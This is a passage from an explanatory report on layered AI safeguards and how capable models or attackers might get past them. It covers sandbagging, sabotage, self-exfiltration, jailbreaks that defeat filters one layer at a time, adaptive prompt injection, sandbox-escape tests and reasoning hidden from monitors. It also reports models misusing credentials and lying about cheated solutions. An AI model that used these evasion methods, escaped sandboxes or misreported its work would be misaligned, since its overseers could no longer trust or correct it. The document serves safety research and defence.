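Small acts matter only if there are many of them, and that makes a pattern easier to see. Suppose a model normally makes mistakes in 10% of its tasks but raises this to 12% in safety research. In 100 tasks, that means 12 mistakes instead of 10, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 tasks, it means 1,200 instead of 1,000, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. This assumes that the developer knows the normal rate for that research. Anthropic is not confident that it could detect sandbagging this way, because fields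 of research differ so much in difficulty. In a summary of *Loss of Oversight* on the forum LessWrong, Taylor lists identifying such diffuse patterns as a neglected area.

### The case that layers leave only poor options

Anthropic's report argues in detail that layers work together. The company relies on automated monitoring, sandboxes, security around the model's weights, review of code before it enters shared systems, and employees who report odd behavior. It thinks that none of these gives very strong assurance alone, but that together they would probably catch a model like Claude Opus 4.6 if the model made many attempts that strongly suggested sabotage.

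The report considers eight ways the model's actions could lead to a catastrophe. For each, it rates how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the hardest action would be, and how much monitoring and related safeguards reduce the risk. The table shows six of the eight.

| Route to harm | How often the model must act | Difficulty | Help from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding effort across safety research | High | Low | Weak |
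| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Low | High | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models | Low | High | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying itself out and operating independently | Low | High | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Weak |

Each of these routes requires a model either to do something difficult a few times or to repeat easy actions very often. Claude Opus 4.6 often made mistakes on difficult tasks, and Anthropic argues that its examination of the model before release would probably have revealed goals consistent enough to produce so many easy actions.

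Catching a small share of attempts may also be enough. Most of the damage from sabotaged research is reversible if someone notices the sabotage fairly quickly, and once Anthropic had found one case, it would look for others. Many copies of a model could share an elaborate plan only as plain text in messages or code, and Anthropic expects at least one person would come across the plan if it reached hundreds of copies over a few days. The company also suggests that catching a model trying to escape by copying itself might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. Taylor is fairly optimistic about current oversight too, and says people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, except perhaps when they do low-quality work.

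On this view, layers can leave some routes open as long as those routes are too difficult, too risky or too minor to be worth much to the model. A model that could only waste researchers' time would still be a problem, but a much smaller one than a model that could disable its monitors.

### The case that a capable model picks what the layers miss

The weak ratings in the last column support the opposing argument. An attacker doesn't have to use a typical route, so safeguards that cover five routes well give no protection if it takes the sixth. For withheld effort, Anthropic relies mainly on its evidence that the model doesn't want to sabotage anything. That is a reasonable argument about Claude Opus 4.6, but it assumes the model isn't a schemer, so it doesn't show that the layers would stop one.

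The model also doesn't have to cause a disaster immediately. Carlsmith is especially concerned about "early undermining", in which a model that is still too weak to escape control quietly damages the work meant to control its successors. Carlsmith compares two programs written for a supervisor who knows little about software. One programmer wants to impress the supervisor and leaves some bugs, while the other designs the program to embezzle from the company. The supervisor may accept both programs, but the consequences are very different.

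AI may also help build the monitors, tests and logs that later oversee AI. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case warn that these safeguards would then no longer be independent of the systems they check. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some safety techniques in reserve for when conditions change. This would also leave a model fewer current safeguards to plan around.

The case for layers also depends on what the model can't yet do. None of the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 thought that better tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic still called its case for ruling out that level of ability "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it has since released more capable models. A model that made fewer mistakes and could plan without writing its plans down would find the difficult routes in the table easier, and the same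 layers would catch it less often.

The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions and controlling what it can do will be enough to prevent harm. Control includes blocking suspicious actions, undoing them, or making the model try again. If these safeguards are enough, developers can tolerate some doubt about a model's aims. Otherwise, they need stronger evidence that the model is trustworthy before they deploy it. Taylor and colleagues think monitoring actions alone is a useful minimum, because it works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but they do not think it is sufficient.

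The dispute is easier to settle for particular kinds of harm than for scheming in general. For Claude Opus 4.6, the argument for layers is fairly convincing when an attack takes several difficult and suspicious steps. It is much weaker for withheld effort, which doesn't need any suspicious steps. The layers may prevent serious sabotage but leave the model's remaining misbehavior harder to detect, as when the bookkeeper switched to padding expense claims. That would still be an improvement if the model could do only minor damage that way.

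Outsiders have little evidence about how well the layers work together. Anthropic did not test its automated monitors from end to end for the Claude Opus 4.6 report. In a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the later model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its adversarial testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged attacks, so if monitors flagged 90% of attacks and the filters kept half of those, reviewers would see 45%.

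Anthropic has also become less confident in its overall conclusion. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low in a pilot report, and the company rated Claude Opus 4.6 the same the following February. By August 2026, it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised the estimate because it was less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

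## Adversarial tests of stacked AI safeguards

Anthropic's case for its layers rests largely on argument, but other researchers have tested stacks of AI safeguards by attacking them. The testers play people who want dangerous help from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon. These people resemble burglars more than dishonest employees, because they come from outside and can usually try again after failing. The tests show how much protection stacking adds against a determined attacker, and a few give weak evidence about whether the attacker becomes easier to notice.

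### A filter on each side of the model

To prevent this kind of misuse, developers commonly combine three layers in a safeguard pipeline. An input filter blocks requests that look dangerous. The model is the second layer, trained to refuse harmful requests. If it answers anyway, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The filters are usually AI models that score how harmful a text looks, and the developer chooses the score at which each filter blocks it. A stricter setting stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

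The layers check partly different evidence. Someone who wants to make a poison might get past the input filter by presenting the question as chemistry homework. But a useful answer has to contain the recipe, so the output filter may still catch it.

A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that a model would normally refuse. Standard jailbreaks can fail completely against a good pipeline, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *STACK* (2026). They built pipelines from models that anyone can download, so they could examine every layer. Their best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model that they prompted with instructions and a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a safety filter that Google had developed from the same model. When Gemma 2 filtered both the inputs and outputs of the guarded model, standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time on ClearHarm, a set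 of requests for help with catastrophic harm, none of which has a legitimate use.

McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack that dealt with the pipeline's layers one at a time, and it succeeded on 71% of the same requests. A version they prepared on a different pipeline succeeded on 33%. They chose this version from several candidates by trying them on parts of the target pipeline, so an attacker with no access to the target might do worse.

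All three tests used the same pipeline. A developer who had run only the standard attacks would have reported a perfect score, but would have learned only that those attacks did not work.

The layers still gave some protection. The 71% figure comes from the best of four versions of the attack, and even that version did worse than a standard attack on the same model without filters. Preparing that version took 507 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, or about three weeks on a single chip, compared with 15 hours for the version used on the other pipeline.

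Commercial pipelines may be stronger or weaker than this one. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary of the study, notes that companies probably use much larger models as filters and train them more extensively. But the researchers let their filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would be far too many for most products. They also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time, so the problem extends beyond laboratory pipelines.

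### Feedback about which layer refused

Miss rates multiply only if an attacker has to get past every layer in the same attempt. Suppose a padlock has three dials with 100 positions each. A thief who can only check whether the lock opens may need a million tries. If each dial clicks in its correct position, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 300 tries.

A pipeline that reveals which layer refused a request lets an attacker work on the layers one at a time. Suppose each of three layers independently lets through one attempt in a hundred. A random attempt gets past all three once in a million. But an attacker who can see which layer refused each attempt can keep whatever worked and change the rest, and so needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total. The difficulties of the layers add up instead of multiplying, which is also true in Lohn's model for attackers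 who learn from each layer they break.

Feedback also makes the attacker harder to catch, because the attacker needs fewer attempts. If someone at the company notices one attempt in a thousand, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 26% chance of being discovered, while one who makes a million is practically certain to be.

The 71% result depended on this feedback, which some commercial systems gave their users at the time of the study. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that all refusals look alike and take equally long, whichever layer they come from. They also advise developers to keep their filters private, not to release similar ones, and to build them from models or data that outsiders can't obtain. Otherwise attackers can practice on a similar filter that nobody monitors.

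This last piece of advice matters because hiding the feedback leaves attackers less to learn from the target, which may lead them to prepare somewhere else. McKenzie and colleagues point out that monitoring would be less likely to catch such an attacker, who sends the target only about 40 requests. At the invented rate of one discovery per thousand attempts, the attacker would have a 4% chance of being discovered.

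The quieter attack also works less than half as often, so the defender may still gain. If nobody ever notices the quieter attack, it succeeds undetected 33% of the time. The noisier attack succeeds undetected less often than that only if the company catches more than about 54% of the people who try it. An attacker who knew the monitoring was this good would already have preferred the quieter attack, so hiding the feedback would change little. Hiding the feedback is therefore most useful to a company that does not watch its users closely.

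The displaced attacker may also face output filters that check an answer as the model writes it, rather than after it is finished. Some companies use such filters, and McKenzie and colleagues say the version of their attack that they prepared elsewhere would not work against them.

### Weak components and weak tests

Much of the best-known evidence against AI safeguards comes from attacks on one defense at a time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads for someone else. The defenses included carefully written prompts, extra training, filters, and checks that rely on a secret. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded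 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The defenses performed much worse against adapted attacks than in fixed tests. One defense, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Two defenses that rely on prompts let through about 1% of the standard attacks and more than 95% of the adapted ones. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of adapted attacks. More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defenses. On a subset of the tasks, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded on every task.

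Against a defense that relies on a hidden check, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with a full description. Keeping this layer secret therefore gave some protection, but not much.

These results are mainly about weak components and weak testing. Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defense in isolation, though they say in passing that stacking more filters doesn't solve the problem and that their attacks worked even against combinations. Arithmetic partly supports them, since three independent layers that each let through 90% of attacks would together let through 73%. However, an attack adapted to one layer may fail against another, so the true figure for a stack could be lower.

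Nasr and colleagues also tested whether defenses could withstand a strong attacker, and said explicitly that they weren't studying how hard the defenses were to break. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Researchers were warning about combining weak defenses long before today's chatbots. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could fool an image classifier and the detector guarding it at the same time. That year, He, Wei and colleagues tested combinations of such defenses and concluded, in their paper's title, that ensembles of weak defenses are not strong.

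### Attackers who learn and defenders who forget

Fixed tests also don't measure what an attacker can learn by failing. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set up 945 contests between AI models in 21 scenarios. In each contest, the defending model had a job, such as judging a research paper or answering support tickets. The attacking model controlled some of the text the defender read and tried to make it leak a secret or reach a forbidden decision. After each failure, the attacker could study the defender's answer and try again, up to 15 times. The defender had no memory of earlier attempts.

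| Defending model | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, so an attacker given more rounds would probably have done better. The increase came from learning as well as repetition. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who remembered their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those with the same number of attempts but no memory won none.

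Memory helped the defender too. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the earlier rounds, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of contests, compared with 57.4% when it could not. Each condition had only 54 contests, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a series of attempts looks more suspicious than any one of them.

The benchmark tests single models, not stacks, but it offers some evidence on whether different models share blind spots. Jain and colleagues recorded successful attacks and replayed them unchanged. The attacks worked again 67% of the time against the model they were developed against, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

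These models evidently share some weaknesses, but far from all of them. That is encouraging for a developer who builds layers from different models. It doesn't show how well such a stack would perform, because an attacker could adapt to all of its layers, and a model that resists a trick may still not notice when it has worked on another model.

The same safeguard can work well in some scenarios and make no difference in others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defending models' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Over six scenarios, attack success fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, attackers won 13 and 10 of 45 contests without the paragraph and none with it. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, they won 18 of 45 both with and without it.

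An attacker who could choose between these scenarios would go after the password. The benchmark assigned each attacker a goal, so it could not show this kind of displacement. If attackers could choose, the average of 26% would be too optimistic, because it includes routes that a sensible attacker would abandon.

### From minutes to hours

None of these studies measured whether stronger defenses made attackers easier to notice. Better figures exist on how much longer attacks now take. UK AISI's red team, whose members pose as attackers, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading system, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. The expert could use an already public weakness against the earlier system but had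 to develop a new attack for the later one.

Several companies had added layers in the meantime, including better training and real-time filters. Because the comparison is between two systems, it doesn't isolate the effect of any one layer. The finished attacks worked about equally well on both systems, so the added safeguards delayed the expert without stopping the attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

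Longer attacks are easier to catch only if the extra time produces requests that someone monitors. An attacker who spends most of that time thinking, or practicing on another system, gives the developer few more chances to catch them. UK AISI reported the hours but not the number of requests or alerts, so its figures show that attacks took longer but not whether they became easier to catch.

The delay also depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, compared different requests to the same model. Jailbreaking it for biological misuse took five hours, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. An attacker who wants to cause trouble and doesn't much care how can switch to an easier category, where the request may also attract less attention, but switching doesn't help someone determined to build a biological weapon.

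Attackers can also leave a well-guarded system altogether. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own equipment and disable its filters, and the developer never sees the requests. Davies estimated that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts them four to eight months behind the best closed models in capability, so the attacker gains privacy but gets somewhat worse help. A company whose safeguards drove attackers to open-weight models would see fewer attacks in its records, just as the police in the earlier example recorded fewer crimes when robbers turned to copying bank cards.

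In 2026 tests, universal jailbreaks still often took only hours to develop. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop one for malicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute tested that model's successor in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. In those rounds, the testers had much more information than a real attacker would, including the reasoning of the model that monitored the conversations, so an outsider would presumably need longer.

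OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best one let an attacker use the model to solve 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking turned off, 10% with OpenAI's original safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI added more. Like the perfect score on ClearHarm, the 0% applies only to the attack that was tested, and it may reveal little about how the safeguards would handle others.

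A universal jailbreak is valuable to an attacker because safeguards that fail against it at one step will probably fail at later steps too. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Its monitors caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity activity in a deliberately difficult test set. If each harmful exchange had an independent 80.6% chance of detection, only about one attacker in 13 million would get through ten of them unnoticed. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can expect much better odds. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its filters, partly so that the same attack is less likely to defeat both.

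### Monitoring across many requests

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, provides the clearest sign that stronger safeguards can expose an attacker. It describes an automated attack on two of the strongest filters in commercial use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter for GPT-5. Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's filters and fully succeeded only once. The automated attack got past both companies' filters, but it needed an enormous number of requests.

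| Target | Requests to develop the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 |

The requests cost a small fraction of a cent each, so the price would hardly deter anyone. Skill is a larger obstacle. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

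The conference paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, confirms that developing the attack causes "a relatively large number of flags", although the attack is difficult to stop in any single exchange. The institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Nobody has shown how quickly such monitoring would have stopped the attack. The institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It thinks repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. That is reasonable, but a test on ordinary accounts would be much more informative, because researchers could record how many requests an attacker sent, how many flags those requests caused, and whether the company acted before the attack was ready.

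Counting each account's flags separates attackers from honest users better than judging requests one by one. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. An honest user who sends a thousand requests a month will average one flag a month, and if the flags are independent, only about one such user in nine million will get ten or more in a given month. A company could therefore investigate every account with ten flags in a month and bother almost no honest users. An attacker who has half of all attempts flagged would reach ten flags after about 20 attempts.

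In practice, the flags are not independent. A biologist who studies viruses or a programmer who tests networks for weaknesses may trigger flags every day. OpenAI acknowledges that restricting whole accounts is a coarse measure in these fields, and gives verified professionals more access through special programs. An attacker could also divide the work among many accounts, much as Philippine importers divided their goods into small shipments. The company would then have to recognize that the accounts belonged to the same attacker.

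For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated systems already look across conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and accounts with repeated violations may face closer monitoring, tighter limits or a ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes stricter treatment of high-risk accounts for the company's next model. The model refuses a wider range of requests from those accounts, and the monitors consider more of their history. One detected attempt can therefore make the next one harder to carry out and easier to detect. An attacker can escape this treatment by opening a new account, at least until OpenAI links the two accounts.

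This kind of monitoring works best while an attacker is still searching for a universal jailbreak, because the search produces most of the flags. Once someone has found one, other people can use it with far fewer failed attempts. If the company bans the person who did the searching but doesn't discover what they found, the attack may return from accounts with clean records.

Unlike the attackers in these tests, a scheming model can't open a new account after a failure, and its developer may hold the records of every copy. If it had to learn by trial and error, as those attackers did, monitoring across many requests should be very effective against it. But a model that already knew the safeguards, or waited for a safe opportunity, might get past every layer on its first attempt, leaving no earlier flags to count.

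## What controlled tests of AI agents show

Researchers study agents that already work inside a company's systems by giving an agent a task in a simulated workplace and leaving it a way to break the rules. They count how often the agent breaks them and how often a monitor notices.

### Breaking out of a simulated sandbox

The most direct evidence on whether a stronger layer exposes an agent comes from AISI's pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor and colleagues follow up *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026. By December they found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

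In one experiment, researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor reviewed their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the experiment by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of attempts. The newest model tested, which AISI calls DERWENT without saying who made it, did so in 32%. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions.

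The exposure formula predicts this contrast. If the monitor had a 20% chance of noticing each suspicious action, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would miss 51% of escapes that take three such actions but only about 1% of those that take twenty.

Complex escapes may also have been easier to catch because their actions were stranger, not only because they took more actions. A developer choosing a sandbox benefits either way, but the reason matters for predicting what a better model could do. It might find a shorter way out of a strong sandbox and avoid the extra actions. Or it might still need all twenty actions but make each one look more ordinary. If that lowered the chance of noticing each action from 20% to 5%, the monitor would miss 36% of the long escapes.

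The monitor often missed escapes from the weakest sandbox because getting out took so little suspicious activity. This counts against the idea that even a weak safeguard is worth having because it forces attackers to do things a monitor can catch. The weak sandbox may still have been better than none, since an agent with no sandbox could reach the outside without doing anything suspicious.

Each agent in the experiment also had to escape from an assigned sandbox, whereas an agent in a real network would presumably choose the easiest escape route.

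The 45% counts only attempts in which the agent both gets out and avoids an alarm, so a higher figure can reflect more escapes, escapes that are harder to detect, or both. Suppose an earlier model got out in 20 of 100 attempts and the monitor missed 14 of those escapes, or 70%. If a later model got out 64 times and the monitor still missed 70%, about 45 escapes would go unnoticed. Both models could instead have got out 60 times, with the monitor missing 14 of the earlier model's escapes and 45 of the later model's. Undetected harm rises equally in the two cases, but only in the second has the later model found a way out that is harder to detect.

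The figure also leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Refusals are a real protection if an agent follows its training. They are less reassuring about a scheming model, which could refuse when asked to escape and then try later.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the product's safeguards turned off. The results therefore apply to one monitor around a deliberately weak sandbox. A released product would have other layers that might have blocked or flagged some of these attempts. A monitor that can read the model's reasoning is the obvious layer to add.

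### Planning without writing it down

Such a monitor helps only if the model writes down what it is planning. AISI therefore tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any working, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would take. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed about six minutes at most. Both figures are estimates of human solving time, and the model may have needed only seconds.

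Outside researchers reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The model did so well that the tasks could barely measure its ability. When the researchers excluded the benchmarks on which its performance no longer varied, the estimate fell to 9.2 minutes, which they think is probably too low.

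The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict when models would reach this point. Their median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably reached this point years ahead of their forecast. It was also much better at tasks in which each step depends on the last, including puzzles, so the improvement was not confined to mathematics.

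These results matter for layered defenses because a layer that requires more planning also tends to make the agent write more incriminating text. For example, suppose a skilled person would need 20 minutes to work out how to escape a sandbox. A model that can do only six minutes' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning would probably have to plan the escape in text that a monitor could read. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth might not, so the sandbox could stop exposing the agent's plan even though it was no easier to escape.

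This comparison is rough because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, while an agent in an unfamiliar system has to try things and see what happens, and those actions leave records of their own. A model that can solve a hard equation without writing out its steps may still need to write notes when its plan depends on what it discovers.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In a post that The Stack quoted, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, summarized the institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra, writing that the model could solve much harder problems without showing its reasoning and also had "greater control over what appears in that reasoning".

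The models' difficulty with very long texts is one reason to expect longer reasoning to be easier to monitor. If a model had a 3% chance of revealing something it was trying to omit in every thousand words, it would do so at least once in about 60% of 30,000-word texts. AISI likewise considers monitoring most useful when misbehavior is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. However, the models in this test were explicitly told to omit things, and AISI does not give figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

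Shorter reasoning may be less revealing even when nobody has told the model to leave anything out. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网. This is one of the few direct observations of how AI agents respond to a detection layer, and the response reduced the evidence that the layer depends on. The finding does not show that the agents were hiding anything, but a monitor that relies on their written reasoning will catch less whether or not they were.

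The bookkeeper described earlier abandoned the watched account only when the chance of getting caught became high enough, but these agents reacted to the mere mention of a monitor. A developer could avoid mentioning the monitor, but some models already assume that people are reading their reasoning. In AISI's tests, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that the evaluators were reading it.

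Reasoning text still reveals a great deal. In an earlier sabotage test, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage roughly twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was significantly more likely to give output that was misleading compared with its reasoning. A monitor that read only the output would probably have missed the mismatch. A later model, Opus 4.7, did not appear to behave this way.

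Reasoning text is becoming less useful for reasons that have little to do with attempts to deceive. OpenAI studied how different stages of development affect what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text, the basic skill they learn first, could do more without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, could increase control over the written reasoning, as could training on text from other models.

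OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. A developer that keeps the same sandbox and monitor when it moves to a new model may therefore have weaker protection.

In May, Taylor was optimistic about catching deliberate misbehavior, partly because AIs admitted to it, but warned that overseers might be playing "on easy-mode". AISI's December results suggest that this easy period is ending sooner for short tasks than for long ones.

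### Tempting agents out of weakened sandboxes

AISI's sandbox experiment mainly tested whether models could escape. Anthropic built a test called Siren to find out whether they would escape without being asked. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that sandboxes are sometimes insecure in ways that are hard to anticipate, so a developer also needs to know what an agent does when it finds a way out.

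Siren places an agent in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and gives it a routine job in software development or operations. Something outside the sandbox would make the job easier, such as a password, a file or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions never say that the agent may leave. Some add pressure, for example by setting a deadline or warning about the consequences of failure. The combinations make up more than 1,700 scenarios, and every model gets the same ones. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the weak one so an agent that escapes can't affect real systems.

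Anthropic ran six of its models through Siren without the safeguards that its products include. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, meaning they used it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Two older models misused outside material much more often, Mythos 5 in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%.

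When the recent models reached outside the sandbox, it usually did not lead to misuse. An agent that only looks outside is a smaller problem than one that takes a password it finds there. But looking still matters for security, because a developer who relies on the sandbox does not expect the agent to see what is outside it.

Anthropic then tried several ways of reducing how often the models reached outside.

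| Change to the scenario | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about failure | A change of at most 6 percentage points |
| Removing text that gave the agent broad authority or told it to search thoroughly | Down 23 to 26 points in five of six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Down 7 to 33 points |
| Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules | Down by 68% to 96% of the original rate |
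| Rules, reporting tool and a check on each action before it runs | Down to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

The fourth row shows a relative reduction, unlike the rows above it. If a model reached outside in 30% of scenarios, a drop of 7 percentage points would leave 23%, while a relative drop of 68% would leave about 10%.

In the choice model, a deadline or an expensive failure raises V, what the agent gains from completing the task. Removing this pressure made little difference, but changing the agent's actual or apparent permissions made a large one. That pattern fits an agent that misjudges its permissions much better than one that has weighed the gains and decided to break the rules, because an agent that already knows it lacks permission won't be stopped by being told so.

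Crime prevention uses similar measures for people who are not very determined. A town can post a notice about littering and place bins nearby, which removes an excuse and makes it easy to comply. Siren's stated rules are like the notice, and its reporting tool is like the bin because it gives the agent an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the job. These measures work on someone who would rather follow the rules, as an agent with a routine task might. But a scheming model would already know that its developers did not want it to leave.

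The action check, by contrast, does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It reviews what an agent is about to do and can stop it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that with all three measures in place, five of the six models never misused anything outside, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of scenarios. This combined result does not show how much the check contributed. For the newest models, the rules alone had already reduced reaching outside to about 2% or less, which left little for another layer to improve.

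To learn how the layers work together against an agent less willing to follow rules, a tester would have to remove the rules and see how much the other two measures achieved without them. Testing an agent that had a reason to ignore the rules would be even more informative.

Clear rules performed well in the tests because the models mostly followed them. A sound technical barrier would also stop a model that didn't, so Faisal goes too far in concluding that clear rules do more than any barrier. Anthropic itself warned that measures such as clear rules can't replace a properly configured sandbox, and that the test results don't measure the risk in real use.

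Even a model that misuses nothing in 1,700 independent scenarios could have a true misuse rate of almost 0.2%. At that rate, an agent that had such an opportunity 10,000 times a day would misuse something about 18 times a day. The uncertainty is somewhat greater still, because the scenarios share sandboxes and baits and so are not fully independent.

### Whether the remaining cases are harder to notice

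Siren's rates do not show whether the few remaining cases were easier or harder to detect than the ones the measures prevented. A tester could find out by running the same monitor on records of the agents' misbehavior from before and after the measures were added, and comparing the share it flagged. But the measures would leave very few cases to compare. If each model ran every scenario once, the 0.1% for Mythos 5 is about two cases.

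Researchers would also need to look for misbehavior inside the sandbox. An agent that can't get the password it needs may stop and say so, as one of Siren's six rules requires, or it may invent a result and report that it has finished. If researchers counted only the agents that reached outside the sandbox, both outcomes would count as successes. Similarly, observers on the streets of Jersey City could not see dates that prostitutes arranged in private.

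A small experiment on a related model found something like the second response. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks where it could cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. On almost every task, Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero.

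When peralice looked closely at the remaining cases, they found that Fable 5.2 had lied about what its solutions did. The model had described them so innocently that, on a first skim, the cases looked like mistakes by the automated grader. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with known flaws. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

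A model that cheats less often could therefore still cheat undetected more often. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of obvious cheating and 50% of well-disguised cheating. If an older model cheats obviously in 30% of runs, the reviewer would catch it in 27% of runs and miss it in 3%. A newer model that cheats in only 10% of runs but always disguises it well would be caught in 5% and missed in 5%. The reviewer would see detected cheating fall from 27% of runs to 5% and would naturally think the newer model was much more honest.

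This is probably the closest these tests come to showing a move toward misbehavior that is harder to notice. It isn't evidence about adding a layer of defense, though, because the two models differ in their training and peralice compared them under the same safeguards. The work also took a couple of days, and peralice warned that all of it was very tentative. Still, the result suggests that a developer should read some of the cases that look like false alarms.

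A direct test of displacement would give an agent one goal and several ways to reach it, block one, and record which of the others it chose and how often the monitor noticed. Siren comes close with its reporting tool, which gives the agent a harmless alternative. AISI's experiment also comes close, by showing how detection changes with the difficulty of the escape. Neither lets the agent choose between attacks that are easier and harder to detect.

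### Borrowed goals and staged attacks

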